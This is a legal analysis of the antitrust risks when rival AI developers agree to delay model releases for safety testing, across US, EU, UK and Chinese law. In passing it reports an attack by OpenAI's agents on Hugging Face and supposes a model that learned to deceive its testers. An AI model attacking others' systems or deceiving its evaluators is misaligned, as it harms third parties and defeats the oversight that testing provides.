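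### What an unlawful agreement costs

A customer who wins an antitrust case collects three times the proven loss (treble damages) plus legal fees. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A and B have 20 million paying subscribers in the United States, and a jury finds that the delay made each subscription worth $2 less per month for six months. The loss would be $240 million and the damages would be $720 million.

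Each company is liable for the whole amount, including the losses of the other's customers. The plaintiffs can collect all $720 million from A, and under *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981) A cannot make B pay a share. If B settles early for $100 million, A still owes $620 million, because courts subtract a settlement after tripling the loss.

This makes a foreign partner riskier for A than a domestic one. In the domestic version, plaintiffs can pursue either company. In the US–China version, nearly everything B owns is out of reach, so A is likely to pay the damages for both companies, including those owed to any American customers B has. The risk in the allied version falls in between because B has a subsidiary in the United States.

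A friendly administration in Washington cannot remove the risk. Federal agencies can decide not to sue, but state attorneys general can sue for treble damages on behalf of their residents, and most states have their own antitrust laws. Private plaintiffs generally have four years to sue, which may be longer than the administration lasts. And the current administration is not especially friendly. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that three days after Amodei's September essay, FTC chair Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new rules, though he described this as his personal opinion. Felstead thinks the prospect of years in court is enough to make a developer's lawyers advise against a pause, even one that courts might eventually uphold.

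Breaking section 1 can also be a crime, with up to ten years in prison for individuals. The Justice Department mostly reserves criminal prosecution for secret price-fixing and bid-rigging, so a published safety agreement would be an unusual target.

The most direct consequence for A is that B may be able to break the promise without being liable to A. If A sues over the early release, B can argue that the agreement was illegal and that no court should enforce it. Two Supreme Court cases show the scope of this defence.

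In *Kelly v. Kosuga* (1959), a man refused to pay for onions he had bought, arguing that the sale was part of a deal to keep onions off the futures market and prop up the price. The Supreme Court made him pay because the sale was a complete transaction at a fair price, whatever else the parties had agreed. It warned that it would rule differently if a judgment would itself carry out the forbidden restraint.

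In *Kaiser Steel v. Mullins* (1982), Kaiser had promised to pay into coal miners' pension and health funds when it bought coal from producers that did not contribute to them. When the funds sued for the unpaid money, Kaiser argued that its promise was illegal under antitrust and labour law. The Supreme Court held that a judge had to hear that defence before ordering payment, because Kaiser claimed the payment itself was unlawful.

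A's claim against B looks like the one in *Kaiser Steel*, because ordering B to stop selling the model, or to pay for having sold it, would enforce the delay. The Evaluator's bill for tests it has already run looks more like the bill for the onions in *Kelly v. Kosuga*, so B would probably have to pay it. A and B should therefore write the testing and reporting duties so that they survive if a court strikes out the delay.

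The defence also weakens the promise before anyone goes to court. In the payoff example, releasing early gains a developer 1 and costs it 3 if it has to pay, so the payment deters B only if B thinks the chance of paying is above one in three. If B's lawyers give the clause a 30% chance of surviving an antitrust defence, the expected payment is 0.9 and B releases, even in the domestic version where A could easily collect. If A could collect only half the time, the clause would need a better than two-in-three chance of surviving to deter B.

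### *Buist v. Anthropic*

Four consumers filed a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September 2026 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other paying subscribers across the country, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They allege that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, which makes a subscription worth less. They seek treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

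The complaint describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", Stan reports, and contains no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman then said OpenAI would not wait for one, and a day later Lehane confirmed that the joint work had already begun. The plaintiffs argue that asking for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one shows intent.

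That last inference is weaker than it sounds. Careful companies often ask their lawyers about things that turn out to be legal, and Amodei asked for cover for conversations, which doesn't amount to admitting a deal. The plaintiffs' bigger problem is showing that the companies made a deal at all. None of the replies to the essay named a speed or a date, so it is hard to say what the companies agreed to do. The plaintiffs can cite *Interstate Circuit*, but the distributors in that case had visibly acted on the invitation. Their case is probably weakest against SpaceXAI, since Musk only endorsed the essay and Lehane did not name SpaceXAI among the companies working together.

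Proof of loss is another weak point in the subscribers' case. They have to show what their chatbots could have done without the alleged pact and put a price on the difference, but they sued less than a week after most of the alleged coordination. They are at least the right kind of plaintiff, because they buy the product in question. By contrast, when farmers sued the carmakers over smog damage to their crops after the 1969 settlement, an appeals court held in 1973 that their losses were too far removed from the market that the alleged conspiracy affected. An injunction would be easier to win than damages because it requires only a threatened loss.

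Consumer antitrust suits against AI companies can fail early. In another California case, ChatGPT users accused Microsoft of weakening OpenAI by forcing it to use only Microsoft's cloud computing. The judge refused to send the dispute to arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim (Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*). That claim concerned a supplier and its customer, but courts are stricter with agreements between rivals.

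By early December 2026, news outlets had reported no ruling in *Buist*. Defendants usually begin by asking the judge to dismiss the case, and *Twombly* will be central if these defendants do. If the complaint survives, the plaintiffs can demand internal messages and release plans, which would show whether anyone slowed down because a rival had promised to.

The plaintiffs do not claim the safety fears are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies control its safety. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down alone, or to companies asking Congress or an agency for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

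## Get permission: exemptions, waivers and review letters

A and B may ask the government, separately or together, to approve their delay. In *Noerr* (1961), the Supreme Court held that competitors do not violate the Sherman Act by lobbying jointly for a law. But no official can simply waive the Act. In the 1930s the big oil companies bought up surplus gasoline to support its price, and later argued that federal officials had known and approved. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), the Court held that the companies had no immunity even if officials had "winked at" the buying, because they had not followed the procedure Congress had set for obtaining it. An agreement to slow down would likewise have no immunity if the White House merely welcomed it.

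### Letters and guidance from the agencies

The Justice Department will say in advance whether it plans to sue. A and B would describe the delay clause in writing before they began to follow it, because the Department reviews only proposed conduct. If satisfied, the Department sends a business review letter stating that it does not currently intend to challenge the plan. It can change its mind later, though it says it has never criminally prosecuted a company over a plan that the company had fully disclosed and the Department had cleared.

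The FTC's equivalent is an advisory opinion. The commissioners can withdraw an opinion they issued themselves, but they will not act against a company for relying on it in good faith before they withdrew it. An opinion from the FTC's staff does not bind the commissioners.

Neither document binds anyone outside the agency that wrote it. The subscribers in *Buist* could still have sued after a favourable letter, and so could any state attorney general.

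Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) objects that these procedures often take months. That delay is a serious problem for a researcher who needs to warn a rival about a dangerous flaw immediately, but less so for A and B, who can wait before signing a contract. The agencies can also act faster when they choose to. In March 2020 they promised to answer requests about the pandemic within seven days, and in early April the Justice Department cleared five medical distributors, including McKesson and Cardinal Health, to work together on supplying masks and gowns.

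A company that doesn't want to ask for permission can follow general guidance, but there is less of it than there used to be. In 2000 the two agencies published guidelines on collaborations among competitors, which said they would not normally challenge a collaboration whose members together held 20% or less of each affected market. That safe zone never covered agreements that were illegal per se, so it would not have settled whether a pause was legal. The agencies withdrew the guidelines as outdated in December 2024. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, notes that Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chair, dissented.

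In February 2026, under new leadership, the agencies asked the public whether to write new guidelines. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked in its comment for guidance on AI safety and security, and RAND and several others made similar requests. According to Just Security, the agencies had issued nothing on AI security by early August. Antitrust experts were still asking for guidance in mid-November.

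### Registering joint research

Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984 because it feared that antitrust law was discouraging American companies from doing research together. It later extended the law, now called the National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA), to joint production and to bodies that set standards. Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason. If the members also notify the Justice Department and the FTC of their names and the venture's aims within 90 days of signing, a winning plaintiff can collect only the actual loss, plus interest and legal fees, instead of three times the loss. The cap also applies to suits by state attorneys general and to claims under state antitrust law. The notice doesn't need official approval, and the Justice Department publishes a summary of it. MLCommons, a consortium that publishes tests of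 AI systems' speed and safety, has used this procedure since 2020.

In the earlier example, subscribers would collect $240 million instead of $720 million. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict output, as Felstead notes, so it probably does not cover the six-month wait. A and B could register the shared testing but would still face treble damages for the delay. Felstead proposes that Congress amend the Act to cover output restrictions triggered by a specific safety problem, if they are temporary and open to review. The delay clause comes close to that description because it has a trigger score and an end date.

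Just Security also considers the Act of little use to AI developers, but because much of the cooperation they need is too quick and informal for a written agreement. A and B have a written agreement, so this objection doesn't apply to them. Even a European or Chinese B could join a registered testing venture. The Act protects joint production only if the main facilities are in the United States and each foreign member's home country treats American companies as well as its own, but it sets no such conditions for research and testing.

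### Emergency agreements under the Defense Production Act

Of the routes already in force, the one that could give the delay the widest protection dates from the Korean War. The Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University, describes the Defense Production Act as allowing industry agreements "in ways that normally would run afoul of antitrust statutes". The power is in section 708, and the government has to begin the process:

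1. The president, or a senior official acting for the president, finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defence, which the Act defines broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure.
2. The official brings the companies together in meetings that a government representative chairs, with notice to the public and a transcript.
3. The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC's chair, finds that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose.

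A company that then keeps to the agreement has a defence against civil and criminal antitrust cases under federal and state law, unless it acted in order to break antitrust law. An agreement lasts at most five years.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used section 708 in 2020, when hospitals were short of protective equipment. It held a public meeting in May, and an agreement on making and distributing medical supplies took effect in August. The agreement let companies share information about supply and demand and coordinate who would produce and ship what, under more detailed plans that FEMA supervised. Even in an acute emergency, with almost everybody in favour, it took effect about five months after the president declared a national emergency.

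That agreement was meant to increase supply, while A and B want to hold it back. Section 708 doesn't rule this out, and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face would give officials some evidence of a threat. But they would have to find that withholding American models helps the national defence, and an administration worried about China might well conclude the opposite.

### The cybersecurity law and the bill modelled on it

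Antitrust worries once discouraged companies from warning each other about hackers. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said antitrust law should not be a roadblock to legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. Companies were still uncertain, partly because the statement did not bind private plaintiffs or the states. In December 2015 Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which lets companies exchange information about cyber threats, or help each other counter them, for cybersecurity purposes without violating antitrust law.

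A developer that shared technical details of an AI-run attack would probably qualify, but one that told a rival its model had learned to deceive its testers probably would not. The law may also lapse. Congress extended it in February only until the end of September 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reports, and in November banks, utilities and other industries asked lawmakers to extend the protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups want cyber threat-sharing law renewed through defense authorization bill*). A developer should check that the law is in force before relying on it.

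In July 2026 two senators and two representatives, one from each party in each chamber, introduced an AI version, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It covers much more than sharing information. Companies could also agree to delay or limit the "release, deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation" of AI, if their exclusive purpose was to reduce one of six kinds of risk:

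- a hostile state, such as China or Russia, stealing, copying or weaponising AI;
- substantial help with chemical, biological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons;
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- AI that people can no longer properly monitor, control or switch off;
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers;
- weak security that lets outsiders reach a model and create one of these dangers, or that lets in a hostile state.

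Before starting the delay, the companies would have to send the Justice Department a written notice of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They would not need the Department's approval, and the Department would have to keep the notice confidential. The test in Schedule 1 of A and B's contract should therefore measure a danger on the list, such as help with biological weapons, rather than general ability, which would be harder to defend.

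The protection is an affirmative defence, so customers could still sue, and the companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and for the permitted purpose. Judges often cannot decide questions about motive until both sides have exchanged documents, so the bill might protect A from damages but not from years of litigation. The Justice Department could also get an injunction against a delay that was likely to increase these risks overall, perhaps because a Chinese developer would use the time to take the lead.

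An earlier text would have given companies less certainty. In June, Representative Bob Latta offered the *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House, 2026), which would have required companies to notify the FTC as well and ended their immunity if either agency determined that they were not acting in good faith. Under the July bill, the government must prove its case to a judge or wait for the companies to fail to prove theirs. A Just Security article argues that the July safeguards make abuse highly unlikely, but it is not a neutral assessment, since its writers had developed a similar proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors.

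*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators at one point in 2026 secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. The July bill had not become law by mid-November. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to start again.

### Permission from a state

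AI developers can also ask a state for permission. *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that a state government can allow AI companies to coordinate on safety without breaking federal antitrust law. *Parker v. Brown* (1943) strongly supports this argument. The case concerned a California programme that limited how much of the raisin crop growers could sell, in order to keep the price up. The programme had no safety purpose, and more than 90% of the raisins went to buyers in other states. The Supreme Court still upheld it, because Congress had not meant the Sherman Act to restrain the states themselves.

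A state can shield an agreement from federal antitrust law only if state law clearly expresses a policy of replacing competition with something else and state officials actively supervise what the companies do. In 2015 the Supreme Court refused immunity to North Carolina's dental board because practising dentists controlled it and no other official supervised it. A California law allowing developers to agree on delays would therefore protect them only if an official reviewed the threshold and the length of the wait and had the power to reject them.

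The immunity also applies only to federal antitrust law. The attorney general of Texas might still use Texas law against a plan that California had approved, and Congress could override the state programme, as the White House has proposed for state AI laws in general.

### Who could still sue

| Route | Could it cover the six-month delay? | Federal agencies | Private plaintiffs | State attorneys general | Foreign authorities |
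|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter or FTC opinion | Yes, if the agency agrees | Protects against the agency that issued it, until withdrawn | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| NCRPA notice | Probably not | Rule of reason, but they can still sue | Actual losses only | Actual losses only | No protection |
| Defense Production Act agreement | Yes, if the government wants it | Defence | Defence | Defence | No protection |
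| Cybersecurity sharing law, if in force | No | Exempt | Exempt | Largely exempt | No protection |
| State-supervised programme | Yes | Immune | Immune under federal law | Immune under federal law; other states' laws may apply | No protection |
| July 2026 bill, if enacted | Yes | Defence, but an injunction is possible | Defence | Largely a defence | No protection |

The last column is the same throughout because an American exemption changes only American law. In the 1988 *Wood Pulp* case, the European Court of Justice held that the European Commission could apply European competition law to American pulp producers, even though American law exempted their export association. The court saw no conflict between the two laws because the United States allowed the association but did not require it.

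### The quarrel of autumn 2026

AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. This goes beyond the narrow waiver in Amodei's September essay.

The industry has also disagreed about whether it needs permission. OpenAI's policy chief said in September that the companies' joint safety work needed no waiver. Yet earlier in the year Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, had testified that because of antitrust concerns its members "have not had a conversation about how to counter" distillation, the copying of a model through its answers. Both may be right, if OpenAI had only testing and standards in mind. Or the companies' lawyers may have become less cautious over the summer without any change in the law.

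Ferguson distrusts companies that ask for regulation and an exemption together because the regulation would create "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy). Large companies can afford compliance departments that new ones cannot, so a rule that burdens everybody equally may still help the leaders, and an exemption would let those leaders cooperate while protected from new competitors. The administration makes the same accusation when it refers to "moat-digging." The objection is a good one against rules that cover every developer, but weaker against rules like California's SB 53, which puts its heaviest duties on companies with large revenues. Ferguson's 2024 dissent suggests that he may be friendlier to guidance than to an exemption.

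Critics of big business also objected to the request for an exemption. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, published in the liberal magazine *Washington Monthly*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call it "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks until better leadership arrives in Washington. But even if developers want an exemption for self-serving reasons, they may still be unable to agree on a delay without one.

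In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published anonymous answers from antitrust experts on whether safety cooperation between AI developers needs special protection. Most opposed an exemption but thought that guidance, review letters or advisory opinions would help. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Others doubted that Congress could write a sensible exemption, or feared that it would soon be out of date. At least one was willing to consider an exemption. The Chamber chose the experts and gives no tally, so the answers don't show how common each view is among antitrust experts generally.

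One respondent pointed out a problem with relying on existing law. The Supreme Court's decision against the engineers who banned competitive bidding arguably stops judges and agencies from weighing safety against lost competition. The respondent concluded that the agencies should issue guidance. But if the Court has ruled out that weighing, agency guidance cannot allow it, and a customer suing A could ask the judge to ignore the guidance. Guidance would be enough for sharing test results, where the legal risk is small and the main obstacle is lawyers' caution, but it can't make a contested delay legally safe.

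Miller, a practising lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, took a more relaxed view in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. He argued that frontier developers have more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests, because several existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight. He is probably right about joint testing. For a delay, the existing choices are a letter that binds one agency, an emergency power that only the government can start, or a state programme that no state has yet set up for AI. In practice, therefore, opposing a new exemption mostly means opposing private agreements to slow down. One of the Chamber's experts openly accepted this and preferred that the government regulate AI in advance.

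### What permission would do for A and B

In the domestic version, A and B could register the testing under the NCRPA and ask the Justice Department for a letter on the whole clause. They would then face little risk of federal enforcement while the letter stood. Subscribers and state attorneys general could still sue over the delay, and B could still escape its promise by arguing that it was illegal.

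An exemption would help much more. If an Act like the July bill raised the clause's chance of surviving an antitrust defence from 30% to 80%, B's expected payment for an early release would rise from 0.9 to 2.4, well above the 1 it gains. However, the bill specifies who must prove good faith only in a case "brought under the antitrust laws", which leaves the question open for A's claim against B, since that would be for breach of contract. B might try to avoid paying by admitting that it had joined for commercial reasons, although its customers could then use the admission against it.

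The allied version needs permission, or at least a good legal argument, in both the US and Europe. If the clause had an 80% chance of surviving under American law and an independent 50% chance under European law, it would have a 40% chance of surviving both. B would then expect to pay 1.2, barely enough to deter it. European authorities could also fine both A and B.

An American exemption could be worth a lot to A in the US–China version, because A would otherwise probably have to pay the damages for both companies. But it might not apply, because the July bill borrows its definition of who may cooperate from the cybersecurity law, which excludes foreign powers, including entities that a foreign government directs and controls. A private Chinese company does not automatically fall into that category, but customers suing A would surely argue that B did. Even an exemption that certainly applied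 would not help A collect from B. With a one-in-ten chance of A getting money out of China, B's expected payment would be 0.24, and B would release early.

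## Test the promise against competition law in Europe, Britain and China

A and B may both be American and sign the delay clause in San Francisco, but if they sell chatbots in Paris and London, the clause has to be lawful there too. Competition authorities look at whose customers an agreement affects and give very little weight to where the companies signed it.

### The law follows the customers

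In the *Alcoa* case of 1945, an American appeals court held that the Sherman Act could apply to a cartel that foreign aluminium makers had formed in Switzerland, if they meant to affect American imports and succeeded. Lawyers call this the effects doctrine. Congress limited it in the Foreign Trade Antitrust Improvements Act of 1982, which introduced the requirement of a direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable effect. That requirement does not apply to imports, and for other foreign trade the effect must also give rise to the plaintiff's claim.

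The Supreme Court applied the last condition in *Hoffmann-La Roche v. Empagran* (2004). Vitamin makers had fixed prices around the world, and buyers from Ukraine, Australia, Ecuador and Panama sued in Washington for treble damages over vitamins they had bought outside the United States. The Court assumed that their losses were independent of the higher prices in America and held that they could not sue there. Back in the lower court, the buyers argued that the cartel could not have kept prices high abroad without also keeping them high in America. The appeals court found that link too indirect.

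A German subscriber who has to wait six months for a better model therefore probably can't collect treble damages in California, but she can sue in Germany. Suppose A and B have 10 million subscribers in the European Union who each lose $2 a month for six months. The loss is $120 million, and European courts don't triple it. They can order A to pay all of it, but a 2014 EU directive lets A recover B's share from B, which American law doesn't allow.

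In *Wood Pulp*, a 1988 case about American and other foreign producers, the European Court of Justice held that European competition law applies to agreements carried out in Europe. Selling to European customers on the agreed terms is enough, even without an office there. The court went further in 2017 in a case about Intel, which had paid the Chinese computer maker Lenovo to delay laptops that used a rival's chips. Intel objected that the chips were for delivery in China. The court replied that EU law applies to conduct abroad if it has foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in the EU, and that Intel's strategy was to keep the laptops off the market everywhere. Intel was accused of abusing its dominance, not of making a pact with a rival, but the case still concerned a delayed launch.

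The law review article *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) concludes that any foreign company with activities or customers in the EU can fall under its competition law. It warns of fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover and of private claims that can far exceed the fine, such as a £14 billion claim against Mastercard on behalf of 46 million British consumers. That case settled for £200 million in 2025, so the threat of private suits in Europe looks smaller than it did in 2021, but the threat of fines does not. The maximum fine under EU competition law is more than three times the maximum for most breaches of the AI Act. The European Commission enforces both laws, and could in theory fine a developer more for agreeing to hold a model back than for releasing it unsafely.

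British competition law covers agreements that companies carry out in the United Kingdom. Since January 2025 it has also covered agreements carried out elsewhere that are likely to have an immediate, substantial and foreseeable effect on trade in the United Kingdom.

Article 2 of China's Anti-Monopoly Law applies the law to conduct abroad that eliminates or restricts competition in the Chinese market. In 2014 the Chinese authorities fined ten Japanese makers of car parts and bearings about 1.2 billion yuan ($200 million) for fixing prices, although the companies had met in Japan. Those parts went into cars that Chinese people bought, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in mainland China, so a Chinese authority would struggle to show that a delay by two such companies restricted competition there.

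The domestic version of the contract has to satisfy American, European and British law, but probably not Chinese law. The allied version has to satisfy the same three, but European officials can also seize B's assets in its home country. Chinese law becomes a serious concern in the US–China version because B's customers are in China.

### Article 101: the ban and the way out

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the counterpart of section 1 of the Sherman Act, prohibits agreements between companies that may affect trade between member states and have the object or effect of restricting competition. Its examples include agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". Section 1 has no such list. A promise to slow the improvement of AI models is close to the words "technical development", while A and B's clause, which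 delays only release, looks more like a limit on production or markets.

If an agreement restricts competition by its object, the Commission doesn't need to prove that it had any effect. Good intentions don't take an agreement out of that category. In 2008 the Court of Justice considered a plan by Ireland's ten main beef processors to cut the industry's capacity by a quarter. Those that stayed in business would pay the others to close their plants. The processors said they were rescuing an industry in crisis, but the court held that the plan still restricted competition by object.

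In a 2014 case, Italy had let a body made up mostly of haulage industry representatives set minimum charges for road transport, reasoning that hauliers who undercut each other would also neglect safety. The court accepted that road safety was a legitimate aim, but found that the rules mentioned it only in general terms and did not show a link between higher charges and safer roads. A and B have a better argument because their wait is tied to tests. A general limit on the pace of development would be closer to the Italian charges.

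An agreement that breaches article 101 is automatically void, so B could raise this as a defence in any court in the EU without waiting for the Commission to act. If the rest of the agreement can stand without the offending terms, only those terms are void, so the testing duties might survive even if the delay term is void.

Paragraph 3 of the article provides an exemption, which the American per se rule does not. In principle any agreement can qualify, even one that restricts competition by object. To qualify, the companies have to prove four things.

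1. The agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress. A and B would point to fewer accidents and better-tested models. They would need evidence that the tests in Schedule 2 find faults that their own tests miss.
2. Consumers get a fair share of the benefit. Subscribers wait longer but receive a safer product.
3. The restriction is indispensable. A and B would have to show that they could not get the same benefit from a shorter wait, or from each testing alone.
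4. The companies don't eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market. Two developers with a third of the market would satisfy this easily. An agreement among every frontier developer would have more trouble, although they could still compete on price and on how good their cleared models are.

European law's treatment of the collective action problem differs most from American law's in the third condition. In an American court, A's reluctance to wait alone helps the customers who sue. The European Commission accepts, in the sustainability chapter of its guidelines on cooperation between competitors, that an agreement may be indispensable because the first company to adopt a costly improvement would otherwise lose out to rivals that didn't.

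But the guidelines also say that cooperation is generally not indispensable where the law already requires companies to meet the standard. The AI Act obliges developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. In September 2026 the EU was insisting that AI companies prove they comply in order to operate there, according to The Jerusalem Post's *EU demands proof of safety from AI firms*. The Commission could therefore tell A and B that they don't need a contract to be careful. Their best answer is that the contract goes further than the Act, which doesn't require six months of outside testing before release.

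### What the carmakers did wrong

In July 2021 the European Commission fined BMW €373 million and the Volkswagen group €502 million for agreeing with each other and Daimler about how well to clean diesel exhaust. Daimler would have owed about €727 million, but it paid nothing because it had reported the others.

Diesel cars can remove harmful nitrogen oxides by injecting a fluid called AdBlue into the exhaust. Using more fluid cleans the exhaust better but requires a larger tank or more frequent refills. At technical meetings over more than five years, up to 2014, engineers from the companies agreed on tank sizes and how far a car should go between refills, and came to a shared understanding of how much fluid the cars would use. The Commission found that each company therefore knew its rivals would not clean exhaust much better than the law required, even though they all had the technology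 to do it. As a result, none of them had to fear that a competitor would advertise a cleaner car.

This was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on a restriction of technical development, with no price fixing or division of customers. The Commission cut the fines by 20% because the case was the first of its kind, so A and B could not count on a similar reduction.

The facts resemble those of the American case against the carmakers over smog, and A and B could give the same reply, that they are holding back the dangerous product, not the safeguard. The decision poses a greater risk to a pacing agreement that limits research. If developers agreed to cap the computing power they use for training, they would limit technical development in general, including that of safer models, and the Commission could cite its decision against them.

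The case also has a lesson for drafting common standards. The agreed tank size became a ceiling because each company knew that the others would not go above it. A shared test could also become a ceiling if A and B both run the tests in Schedules 1 and 2 and quietly understand that neither will run any others. They should state that each may test more strictly and advertise the results. The Commission told the carmakers which parts of their cooperation had been acceptable, such as a common design for the AdBlue filler neck and joint work on dosing software. Sharing tools for AI testing is probably acceptable too.

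### Where public aims count

European law has allowed competitors to agree to take products off the market. Around 2000, the Commission exempted an agreement under which the companies that sold nearly all the washing machines in the EU stopped making or importing the least efficient ones. Some buyers lost the cheapest models, but the Commission reasoned that buyers would recover the extra cost through lower electricity bills, and that the benefit to society from reduced pollution was more than seven times that cost. This is the best precedent A and B have in Europe, because an industry agreed not to sell products that fell short of a standard. However, the costs and benefits were easy to calculate in that case. The Commission's economists would ask A and B for a similar calculation, and nobody can calculate the expected damage from an untested AI model with anything like that precision.

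The Commission stopped giving individual exemptions in 2004, and companies now judge for themselves whether they meet the four conditions. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, concludes that Europe has no waiver to grant and that the only soft safe harbour the Commission has since written for competitors' standards covers sustainability. Both points are broadly right but make Europe sound more closed than it is. The Commission can still write guidance letters on new questions, as it did in 2020, when it told makers of generic medicines how they could coordinate production for hospitals. A letter doesn't bind national courts, so it gives about as much protection as an American business review letter.

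The 2023 guidelines also have a safe harbour for ordinary technical standards. It requires that anyone affected can take part in setting the standard, that the procedure is transparent, that everyone can get access to the standard on fair terms, and that nobody is obliged to comply. A and B's testing method could meet those conditions if they opened its drafting to other developers, but their delay clause could not, because its whole purpose is to oblige them to comply.

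The sustainability safe harbour is more promising because it allows participants to bind themselves to a standard, as long as outsiders remain free to ignore it. Participants must also be free to go further than the standard, and the companies must exchange no more sensitive information than they need to. Either the standard must not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or the participants' combined market share must not exceed 20%. The guidelines define sustainability broadly enough to include human rights and resilient infrastructure. A lawyer could argue that this covers preventing AI systems from attacking hospitals or power grids, but nobody has tested the argument. The frontier developers together have far more than 20% of their market, so they would have to show that six months without the latest model is not a significant loss of quality.

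Under the same guidelines, a company can count benefits to the wider public if the customers who pay for them are a large enough part of the people who benefit, as when drivers who buy cleaner fuel also breathe the cleaner air. Most chatbot subscribers would also suffer from a serious AI accident. On this point A and B would be better off under EU law than under US law, because US courts have not made an exception for dangers to third parties. Hua and Belfield expect cooperation that raises concerns in the EU to raise similar ones in the United States. They are probably right about what the two systems prohibit, but the systems differ in what they accept as a justification.

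Britain's ban and its four conditions closely follow the European ones, which it copied before leaving the EU. In October 2023 its regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), published guidance on environmental agreements that is more generous than the EU's. For agreements that fight climate change, companies may count the benefit to all British consumers, even if only a few of them buy the product. The CMA also invites companies to discuss their plans with it, and promises not to fine those that do so openly and follow its advice.

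The reasoning fits dangerous AI well, because a badly tested model, like one country's greenhouse gases, would harm people who didn't buy the product. But the CMA limited the approach to the environment, and justified it partly by the scale of climate change and Britain's binding targets for cutting emissions. There is no binding target for AI risk, so the CMA would have to extend its guidance before A and B could rely on it.

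Under the Competition Act 1998, a British minister can exclude an agreement from the ban if there are "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy", a power that Brussels lacks. Ministers have used it for work on warships and, in 2020, to let supermarkets coordinate on stock and staff during the pandemic. Such an order would fully protect the six-month delay under British competition law, without the need to prove the four conditions, but it would not protect the same delay in France.

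### China's ban and who can lift it

Article 17 of China's Anti-Monopoly Law prohibits competitors from agreeing to limit output or sales, or to restrict the development of new technology or products. The delay clause could fall under the first prohibition, and a cap on development under the second. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) enforces the law, together with the provincial agencies it authorises. It can fine a company between 1% and 10% of its sales in the previous year. Injured customers can sue, and courts can declare the contract void.

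Article 20 exempts several kinds of agreement. Some resemble the European grounds, such as agreements to improve technology or to unify product standards. Another ground covers agreements that serve the public interest. The law lists saving energy, protecting the environment and disaster relief only as examples, so this ground could also cover AI safety. Companies that rely on any of these grounds must also prove that the agreement will not severely restrict competition and that consumers will share the benefit.

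Two other grounds require no such proof. One protects legitimate interests in foreign trade and economic cooperation. The other covers anything that a law or the State Council, China's cabinet, provides for. In the US–China version, B's surest protection at home would therefore be a State Council rule that permits the delay. A ministry's instruction would be less secure, since the law forbids government agencies from abusing their powers to force companies into prohibited agreements.

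SAMR has no system for granting exemptions on application, so a company usually claims one after an investigation has begun. An American developer would have to guess how SAMR, part of a government that wants Chinese AI to catch up, might treat a pact that slowed a Chinese national champion.

One Chinese case shows what could happen if A sued B in China. Brick makers in Yibin, Sichuan, agreed through their trade association that some would stop production and the others would pay them for it. One who had stopped later sued because the payments had ended. A lower court awarded him damages, but the Supreme People's Court reversed the decision in 2020. It held that the law compensates victims of a cartel, not its members, and that paying him would amount to sharing out the cartel's proceeds. If a Chinese court found the delay clause unlawful, A would be in the same position as this brick maker,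 who had kept his side of the deal.

### The vitamin C case: when a state gives the order

Companies accused of breaking competition law sometimes argue that their government required the conduct. A long-running test of that argument began in 2005, when Animal Science Products, a Texas maker of livestock supplements, and an American vitamin distributor sued Chinese producers of vitamin C, including Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical, alleging that the producers had fixed export prices and limited supply.

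The producers did not deny coordinating. China's Ministry of Commerce then filed a brief in the New York court, the first by a Chinese government body in an American court. The ministry wrote that Chinese law had required the companies to agree on prices and quantities through a chamber of commerce it supervised, and that customs blocked any shipment whose contract lacked the chamber's stamp.

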